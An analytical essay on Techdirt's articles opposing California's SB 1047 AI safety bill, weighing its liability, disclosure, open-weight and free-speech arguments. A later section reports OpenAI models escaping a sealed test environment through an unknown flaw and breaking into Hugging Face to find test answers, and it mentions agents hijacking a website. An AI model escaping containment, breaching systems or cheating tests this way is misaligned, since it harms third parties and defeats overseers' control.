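# Techdirt's opposition to California's SB 1047 and its response to Newsom's veto

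## What SB 1047 would have required and what Techdirt published about it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Two of the most cited AI researchers backed the bill. Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The technology-policy blog Techdirt also opposed it, publishing one article about it before the veto and two after.

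Descriptions of SB 1047 from different months often conflict because the bill went through ten amended versions. The relevant version for judging the veto is the one Newsom received, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

### Which models the bill covered

The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, a measure of how much computing went into the model) and more than $100 million worth of computing. The developer would reasonably estimate that cost from average cloud prices when training began. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office described such systems in a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, as "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today", so by that description the bill's duties would apply only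 to future models.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would have changed only with inflation. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill and went through the amended text clause by clause, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that as computing got cheaper, 10^26 operations would before long cost less than $100 million, and the cost threshold would then determine who was covered. The agency could exempt more models by raising the computing threshold, but lowering it would not bring in a model that cost less than $100 million.

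### What counted as a critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill concerned the risk of a "critical harm", which a covered model or a derivative of one had to cause or "materially enable". The definition had four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
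- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct led to death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and would have been a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence (or soliciting or abetting one) had a human done it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public elsewhere. The second was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The definitions set no number for "mass casualties", and the fourth category of harm that the bill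 did cover was open-ended, though limited to harms of "comparable severity" to the other three.

### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them, which excluded copies that other people had already downloaded.

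The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing its safeguards, its tests for critical-harm risk and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The tests would have had to address what might happen after other people modified the model. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying out the protocol, and the company would have had to review it every year and publish a copy. It could redact the published copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the state Attorney General could request the full version.

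Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

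Once the model was in use, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2026, and publish the audit report, with redactions on the same terms. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use to cause or enable such a harm.

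SB 1047's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. The bill would have barred developers from preventing employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules. It would also have protected employees who warned those officials that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules to cover and the company was fully complying with the law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have counted as employees under these protections.

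Beyond its rules for developers, the bill would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. It would also have required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature later provided the money.

### Copies and fine-tuned versions

Few companies train AI models from scratch. Many more fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new data to suit a task. The final text of SB 1047 classified these modified models by computing power and cost.

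| What someone does with a covered model | Status in the final text | Who has the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged, modifies it without fine-tuning, or combines it with other software | Derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with less than 3×10^25 operations | Derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with 3×10^25 operations or more | New covered model | The fine-tuner |
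| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Missing from the list of derivatives | Not the fine-tuner |

The drafting behind the last row is unclear. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives mentions only runs that cost more than $10 million, so read literally, a model fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a covered model nor a derivative. Supporters read it differently. thezvi wrote that the original developer remained responsible for cheaper fine-tunes, and a court would probably have agreed, since the bill included an instruction to construe it liberally. Even the literal reading would not have freed the original developer from responsibility. Its testing had to cover "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning at any price and the removal of safeguards, and a covered model could still "materially enable" a harm that someone caused through a cheap fine-tune. Under either reading,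 the small company doing the fine-tuning had no developer's duties.

### How the state would have enforced it

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General bring a civil suit against a developer. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for each later violation 30 percent. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and about $30 million. The developer could also have owed damages, punitive damages and legal fees.

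These percentage penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. That is a much lower bar than a critical harm, and summaries at the time tended to miss it. Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote* quoted a TechCrunch report saying that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. But under the California Legislature's final wording, an imminent threat or an injury far short of mass casualties was enough for a penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop or correct conduct, without showing that harm had already happened.

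Much would have depended on "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which requires the precautions a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances. The bill listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

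### Passage and the August amendments

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's log of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly's appropriations committee approved it with substantial amendments on 15 August. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later.

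Two announcements from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener give slightly different counts from the official record, which is more reliable. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49 to 15, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29 to 9. The official record also shows that opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over the summer, although most of the August changes had made the bill milder.

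*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the amendments. The bill had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The amendments changed this to "reasonable care" because, Calvin explained, models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, and with it any new criminal liability. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The same amendments added the limit on penalties without harm or imminent risk and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated, had suggested many of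 the amendments.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which earlier drafts required them to send only to the regulator, and the rules for auditors became binding. The final text also moved the start of audits to 2026, from the 2028 date proposed in an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis.

### The supporters' case

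Wiener mainly argued that the bill asked for little that was new. He called it a "light touch" measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". A company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, so a law would hold them all to it. His office added that Congress was paralyzed and President Biden's executive order on AI might not last, which left the job to California, where many of the leading developers worked. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on machine learning, endorsed the bill, and Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduced a statement the sponsors made after the veto, which counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several large unions among their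 supporters.

The argument about existing promises is strongest for testing and cybersecurity, because Wiener's office said in February that several large developers had already committed to both. It is weaker for the outside audits, 72-hour reports and penalties, which made the bill enforceable, because the office did not list them among those commitments.

### Techdirt's three articles

Techdirt, founded by Mike Masnick, covers technology law and policy and has long been skeptical of attempts to regulate the internet. It published little about SB 1047, considering how much attention the bill attracted. According to its article on the veto, the site had written about the bill only once before because Newsom had seemed likely to veto it all along.

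The one earlier piece was a guest article by Jess Miers, then a visiting assistant professor of law at the University of Akron. Techdirt's *SB 1047*, whose full headline calls the bill "California's Recipe For AI Stagnation", came out after the final votes and before Newsom's veto on 29 September. Miers urged him to veto the bill, arguing that its duties were vague and costly and that it would discourage companies from letting others adapt their models. Hers is the only one of the three articles to work through the bill's provisions, so Techdirt's legal argument depends almost entirely on her reading of them.

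Techdirt published a short opinion piece, *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, soon after the veto. The piece welcomes Newsom's decision, criticizes some of his reasons and predicts another such bill the following year.

The last article, Techdirt's *2024* (2024), is a year-end review by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter "AI Panic". It is about the fear of human extinction from AI and how that fear has influenced lawmakers. It mentions SB 1047 in only a few sentences, as one of two "cautionary tales" along with the European Union's AI Act.

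## The objections to the bill's developer duties and liability

### "Reasonable care" as a legal standard

Miers argued in Techdirt that nobody could know in advance what "reasonable care" required. A developer would have had to keep up with changing best practice and follow its own safety protocol, and could have faced "endless legal battles" over whether it had done enough. The worry is fair for a young industry. In 2024, courts judging a company that trained a model with 10^26 operations would have lacked the decades of settled practice and earlier cases they can use to judge a surgeon or a trucking company.

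The bill's timetable made the problem worse, because penalties could apply to violations from 1 January 2026, but the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. For up to a year, the state could have penalized a company for failing to meet a standard that no official had yet explained. The four factors for judging care were also "relevant but not conclusive", so a company that fully followed its protocol could still have lost in court.

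Supporters replied that developers already owed this duty to everyone. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the state Senate's judiciary committee listed that rule as existing law in its analysis of the bill. According to thezvi, reasonable care is the default in common law, which judges develop case by case, and it never requires anyone to prove that a product is safe. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* explains that this kind of fault-based liability has existed for centuries and that its standard is deliberately loose because no legislature can list every precaution for every activity.

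This reply is correct but incomplete, because the bill would have added to ordinary negligence law. A negligence claim normally needs an injury, whereas the Attorney General could have acted on an imminent threat. The bill would also have made it clearer who was responsible. A company being sued can argue that it did not cause the harm because its AI system acted on its own. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 316, a 2025 bill that removed this defense, treated the defense as a real gap in the law. An article in Lawfare welcomed SB 1047's duty of care as a step toward judging the people who build and manage AI systems instead of the technology.

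"Endless" litigation is probably an exaggeration, since the bill let only the Attorney General sue over the developer's safety duties. It might have led indirectly to some private lawsuits, because California's evidence rules let an injured person cite the breach of a safety statute as a sign of negligence.

The law professor Gabriel Weil thought the bill would make developers liable too rarely. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) analyzed a spring draft that required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Weil expected the state to find it "extraordinarily difficult" to prove a violation if nobody had yet thought of a better precaution. He preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law already applies this standard to blasting and hazardous waste disposal. Strict liability would end the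 arguments over what counts as reasonable, but Miers would hardly have welcomed the added cost to developers.

Given Weil's analysis, developers probably would not have lost many of these cases. The analysis is a weaker response to Miers's objection about cost, because a company can spend years on a lawsuit even if it wins.

### Hazards that nobody foresees

Miers also argued that developers cannot fully explain how their models work, so they cannot confidently rule out dangers they have not thought of, especially in versions that others have modified. She wrote that a developer would first have to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", and she criticized the bill's language about "hazardous capabilities" as vague. Neither phrase appears in the bill's final text.

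The positive safety determination and the limited duty exemption both come from earlier drafts of the bill. The original bill's positive safety determination required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. In April 2024 an amended draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced this requirement with a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could choose to claim. A later California Legislature draft softened the test to "reasonable assurance". A California State Assembly committee then proposed dropping the exemption. This part of Miers's article was therefore months out of date when it appeared.

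She also wrote that developers could not release a model unless they could certify that it posed no unreasonable risk "either now or in the future". The final text gave developers until 30 days after release to submit a signed statement of compliance and did not require them to certify the model's future safety.

The argument is partly right. Reasonable care does not require anyone to foresee the unforeseeable, but the ban on releasing dangerous models applied whenever "there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, whatever the developer knew. On a strict reading, a company that tested diligently and still missed a danger would have broken the law. A court would probably have considered what the company could have known, since whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on the information available, but a cautious lawyer could not have promised that. The catch-all category of critical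 harm added to the uncertainty, because a developer cannot easily test for "other grave harms", even if only catastrophes qualify.

Miers and Weil agree that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe, but they disagree about who should bear the loss when something unforeseen goes wrong. Weil would hold the developer liable, because a company that can leave others to bear the losses from its risks will take too many of them. Miers feared that legal uncertainty would slow development during a global race. Under the final text, a careful developer would mostly have escaped liability for an unforeseeable disaster, which is closer to Miers's preference than to Weil's.

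### Audits, reports and candor

Miers argued that red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, works best in private. She said that if an auditor or the Attorney General might learn of every flaw, developers would have reason to test less and might "try their hardest to not 'know'" about problems. She cited the legal scholar Eric Goldman's view that mandatory reporting makes companies more guarded.

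Of the bill's provisions, the yearly statement of compliance best supports her argument. In it, a company would have had to give the Attorney General, who had the power to sue, the outcome of its critical-harm assessment and an estimate of the risk that its own protocol might be insufficient. The bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, but it did not exempt these statements or incident reports.

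Other provisions would have rewarded thorough testing. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have weighed the "quality and rigor" of its investigation, so a company that avoided looking for flaws would have weakened its defense. The 72-hour reporting rule would have applied to a flaw found in testing only if it met the bill's definition of a safety incident.

SB 53, Wiener's narrower 2025 law, provides some evidence about how companies behave under disclosure rules. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state, but it does not require outside audits.

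One early case went roughly as Miers would have predicted. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reported that the company had rated a new coding model "high" for cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, because it had apparently released the model without the safeguards its own framework required at that level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A company that had rated its model lower, or written a vaguer framework, would have been harder to accuse. But this was one disputed allegation, and it did not stop OpenAI from disclosing much worse things that summer.

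In July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models used an unknown flaw to get out, then broke into the company to look for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this because the law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state official confirmed at an August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

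Companies made the most informative disclosures of 2026 voluntarily, which gives Miers some support. OpenAI had disclosed another escape the day before, and Anthropic and Meta later described incidents of their own, even though California's Attorney General had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

Voluntary disclosure also had gaps. Hugging Face had announced the breach days before OpenAI came forward. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which its agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face episode, but it limited their investigation to 18 days, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have given a yearly auditor the right to unredacted material.

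Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has a good case because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own and made no exception for tests. The state would still have had to show that stealing test answers "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that.

Published safety frameworks are a second source of evidence. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the companies' accounts of what had changed. By a strict count, the companies failed to fully identify 64 percent of the material changes. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to omit these from their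 accounts than changes that strengthened one. The study shows that a company can publish a document as required and still leave readers unsure what has changed. However, AI models did much of the coding, and no human independent of the author checked it. The study also did not compare revisions before and after SB 53, so it cannot show whether the law made companies more guarded.

There is no official count of incidents to settle the matter, and the state's first anonymized summary of SB 53 reports is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

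OpenAI opposed both of Wiener's bills but has since changed its position. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked for a tougher law. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, it also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. This support suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect outside scrutiny to ruin its red teaming, though it may also hope to influence the standards.

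### Small firms and cheaper computing

Miers predicted that the bill would reach smaller companies within five to ten years, because better chips would make 10^26 operations affordable for them. She was right about the early drafts. The definition in the California Senate's analysis set a threshold for computing power but no minimum cost. Weil noted that it also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, increasingly cheap models would have met that test.

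The final text added the $100 million cost test. Miers mentioned it in Techdirt, but her prediction holds only without it. Suppose computing costs $1.20 per 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations costs $120 million. The bill would cover a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations. If prices halve, the same run costs $60 million and falls outside the bill. At the new price, a developer would have to use about 1.67 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

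| Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | Computing needed to be covered | Cost of the cheapest covered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | $120 million | 10^26 | $120 million |
| $0.60 | $60 million | 1.67 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| $0.30 | $30 million | 3.33 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| $0.15 | $15 million | 6.67 × 10^26 | $100 million |

The prices are invented and the table ignores inflation, but the pattern holds for any prices. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of the cheapest covered run can fall to $100 million, but not below it.

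Her argument is stronger for companies that fine-tune a covered model heavily enough to become developers themselves. At the first price in the table, the required 3 × 10^25 operations cost $36 million. As prices fell, the cheapest qualifying run would have dropped to just over the $10 million minimum, and the bill would have covered some smaller, though still well-funded, companies.

The bill valued computing at average cloud prices, so a startup using donated or heavily discounted machines might also have crossed the $100 million threshold without spending that much itself. If training budgets rose across the industry, more companies would have crossed it regardless of computing prices.

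Miers also worried that companies would keep their models small to avoid the bill and that demand for advanced chips would disappear. A company planning a $105 million run would have had good reason to trim it to $99 million, but one planning a $1 billion run seems much less likely to have cut it by 90% to avoid an audit. SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold, and Ziosi described "striking advances" in AI in the year after it passed. This is only weak evidence about SB 1047, because that bill's duties were heavier.

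She added that larger models make fewer errors and may therefore be safer. That may be true in ordinary use, but a model that makes fewer errors is also better at hacking. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was more capable than any model OpenAI had released at the time.

### The First Amendment and the right to code

Finally, Miers argued that limits on developing and releasing models could infringe a constitutional "right to code". She relied on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department classed the program as a munition, so he needed an export license. He sued in 1995. A federal district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and then that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get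 official permission before they speak. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the decision by two votes to one in May 1999.

Miers did not mention that the Ninth Circuit agreed that September to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place, because the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000 and the case went back to the district court. The judge dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The withdrawn opinion is therefore not binding precedent.

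The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The Second Circuit agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but gave the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

The *Bernstein* panel stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and it did not decide whether the machine-readable version of a program has the same protection. A model's weights, by contrast, are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas. SB 1047 also had no licensing system, so developers would have decided for themselves whether they could release a model. A First Amendment challenge would have had its best chance if the Attorney General had asked a court to stop someone from publishing a model's weights, since an injunction would have been an official order against publication.

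Miers also compared generative AI to social media, where the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output in the same way. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

She could have made a stronger argument about compelled speech. On 4 September 2024, six days after SB 1047's final vote, the Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to state views on contested political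 questions. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the provisions.

The ruling would have helped Miers most against the yearly statement of compliance. A company would have had to give its opinion on the "nature and magnitude" of the disasters its model might cause, and experts disagree about that too. The ruling would have helped her less against incident reports and test records, which are mostly factual.

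Another Ninth Circuit decision from the previous month, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, suggests which disclosure duties the court might have allowed. The judges objected to a law that made websites assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content, because the assessment amounted to a judgment about lawful speech. They added that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A report on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon looks more like a disclosure of those other risks. Even if a court had struck down the compliance statement, the bill's severability clause would have kept its other duties in force.

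## The objection that the bill would deter open and modifiable models

Most start-ups cannot afford to train a large AI model, so they adapt one that a bigger company has trained. Some do this through the bigger company's paid service. Others download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can run or change it. Miers predicted in Techdirt that SB 1047 would cut off much of the supply of these models.

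She argued that the bill would make companies such as Google and OpenAI liable for what other people did with modified versions of their models, and for every later change, so they would hesitate to allow modifications. She predicted that investors would see open models as "liability-laden investments", the small companies that built on them would disappear, and the few firms able to train their own models would dominate. Democrats on the House Science Committee made the same prediction in a published letter to Wiener: "The natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models."

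In its article on the veto, Techdirt counted harm to open source among the "legitimate concerns" about the bill, but added, without giving examples, that some other critics "went a little overboard". One possible example is the claim that the bill would send AI developers to prison, which Wiener attributed to people at the venture capital firm a16z. He called it "absolutely false" in a Lawfare podcast, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). His denial was slightly too categorical, because the August amendments had not yet removed the bill's perjury penalty.

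### Wiener's amendments

Wiener said that he supported open source but would not exempt it, because open models carry risks too. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he promised in June 2024 to clarify that the shutdown requirement would cover only copies in a developer's possession, and that developers would not be liable for models that someone else had significantly fine-tuned.

The shutdown amendment limited the duty to computers and storage devices "within the custody, control, or possession" of the developer, as quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The fine-tuning amendment at first set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing used for the original model, and would have required original developers to give users enough information to work out when they had crossed it. The final text used fixed amounts of computing and money instead.

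Once someone has fine-tuned an open model heavily enough, Wiener told Frazier, it "becomes effectively someone else's model".

### Two fine-tuning examples

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight covered model that cost $200 million to train and spends $200,000 fine-tuning it to answer legal questions. Under the bill's final text, the start-up would not count as a developer, so it would have none of a developer's duties.

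If a larger firm spends $12 million fine-tuning the same model and exceeds the computing threshold of 3×10^25 operations, it becomes the developer of a new covered model. Its duties as developer begin before it starts fine-tuning.

| Duty | $200,000 fine-tune | $12 million fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol, testing, yearly audit and compliance statement | Original developer, for the model it released | Each company, for its own model |
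| Considering what later modifications could do | Original developer | Each company, for its own model |
| Reporting safety incidents in the modified version | Original developer, if it controls that copy | The firm that fine-tuned it |
| Being able to shut the modified version down | Original developer, if it controls that copy | The firm, for copies it controls |

The first column follows the supporters' reading, in which the original developer remains responsible for cheap fine-tunes. Because the start-up downloaded its copy and runs it on its own machines, nobody is required to report incidents involving that copy or to be able to shut it down.

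The second example also depends on cheaper computing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in July 2024. At that price, $12 million buys only 1.2×10^25 operations, so the firm's model would have been a derivative and the original developer would have kept the duties. The price would have to fall by 60 percent for $12 million to buy enough computing to make the firm a developer.

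These examples contradict Miers's claim that the bill would force people who modify models to "conduct safety assessments every time they make updates". The start-up would never have had to conduct one. According to Calvin, no agency could have lowered the $10 million floor, and a company that started from an already fine-tuned model would have counted only its own spending. Miers's claim is more accurate for a large developer that updates its own covered model, because the bill also required an assessment before the release of derivatives.

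The bill's text was confusing enough to mislead lawyers. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, listed fine-tuned models that exceeded both the computing and cost thresholds as derivatives, but the bill classified them as new covered models.

### The original developer's risk

Miers's objection was stronger when applied to the company that trained the model. Suppose a criminal uses the start-up's version in a cyberattack on a power grid that causes $600 million in damage. The Attorney General could sue the original developer if it had failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing how easily fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards. The penalty for a first violation could reach $20 million, a tenth of the training cost, and the state could also seek damages. The start-up could be liable only under other laws.

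The developer could not have used its license to pass this risk on, because the California Legislature's final text would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone in exchange for access to a product. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* argues that broad liability waivers have been central to the success of open-source software, for giant companies as well as lone programmers. SB 1047 would have limited their use for the largest models.

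Even heavy fine-tuning would not have ended the original developer's responsibilities as cleanly as Wiener suggested. The developer's protocol would still have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

According to Calvin, the original developer would not have been responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

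Miers's prediction is also weaker for models that stay on their owner's computers. She cited OpenAI's marketplace for customized versions of GPT, but OpenAI runs those versions itself, so it can monitor, change or withdraw them. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do any of this to the copies people have downloaded.

### The strongest case for withholding weights

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) showed how little work it takes to undo a developer's training. Alibaba had tuned its open model Qwen 2 72B to follow the Chinese government's line on politics. Other developers fine-tuned it into a version called Dolphin, using about 0.03 percent of the original training time. When a researcher asked about detention camps in Xinjiang, Qwen 2 called them "a complete lie", while Dolphin replied that China had detained an estimated one million or more people. Fine-tuning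 can likewise remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack.

Lee argued that Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, could not stop strangers from removing its safeguards. If it had to vouch for modified versions, it might be able to comply only by not publishing weights at all. He compared such a requirement to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. He also doubted that Meta could predict whether a court would weigh a model's benefits, such as finding security flaws, against the damage from an attack, and he expected cautious lawyers to advise against release.

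Lee was writing about a draft that required "reasonable assurance". The August change to "reasonable care" weakened his argument, because that standard balances costs against benefits, as thezvi pointed out. But the final text's ban on releasing dangerous models also applied if the danger came from a derivative. A company testing an open model would have had to assume that someone would remove the safeguards. If the model was too dangerous without them, the company could have sold access to a guarded version but not published the weights.

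Supporters thought the bill should work that way. If it stopped a release, thezvi told Understanding AI, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee accepted this logic for models that threatened human survival, but not for ones with more ordinary risks. They largely agreed about what the bill might do to a dangerous open model, but disagreed about how dangerous such models were likely to be. The supporters' reply does not address the more persuasive part of the objection, which is that a nervous legal department might withhold a safe model.

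Howard proposed regulating deployment, meaning the use of a model in a working product, rather than the release of weights. That would protect open developers, but it would do little to stop a criminal who downloads the weights and ignores the rules.

### BERT and the models that start-ups already had

Miers illustrated her argument with BERT, a Google language model that many companies have fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. She called it "a covered model under SB 1047", but it did not meet the thresholds in her own article. She put the computing for GPT-3 at about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's 10^26 threshold, and described that as far too low to qualify. BERT came out in 2018, two years before GPT-3, and has a few hundred million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

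The bill would not have covered any model then on the market. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported in August 2024 that "no current AI models have hit that threshold." Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it that July, took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. Start-ups could have kept using and modifying all these models, but they stood to lose access to later, larger ones.

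### The comparison with online platforms

Miers also objected that liability for other people's modifications contradicted "long standing legal principles" about online platforms. She did not name a law, but the main one is Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The protection does not cover content that the company itself helped create.

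As a legal argument, the comparison is weak. A platform doesn't write its users' posts, whereas the developer made the model that the start-up modified. SB 1047 would also have penalized the developer for its own lack of care, not automatically for whatever a user did. The bill would not have applied where it conflicted with federal law, so model developers would have kept any protection a court found they had under Section 230.

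The comparison with website liability works better as a warning about incentives. A website that could be sued over any post would delete many harmless ones, because it cannot check them all. A developer has even less control over downloaded weights, since it cannot delete them. But a developer can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, while a website cannot review future posts.

### Start-ups and the largest firms

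When critics charged that the bill would entrench big technology companies, Wiener pointed out that Google and Meta opposed it. Their opposition is some evidence against the charge, but a company can fight a law that costs it money even if the law would hurt its rivals more. Meta also had a particular reason to object, because it gave its models away. Companies that sold access to closed models would have found the rules on derivatives easier to follow.

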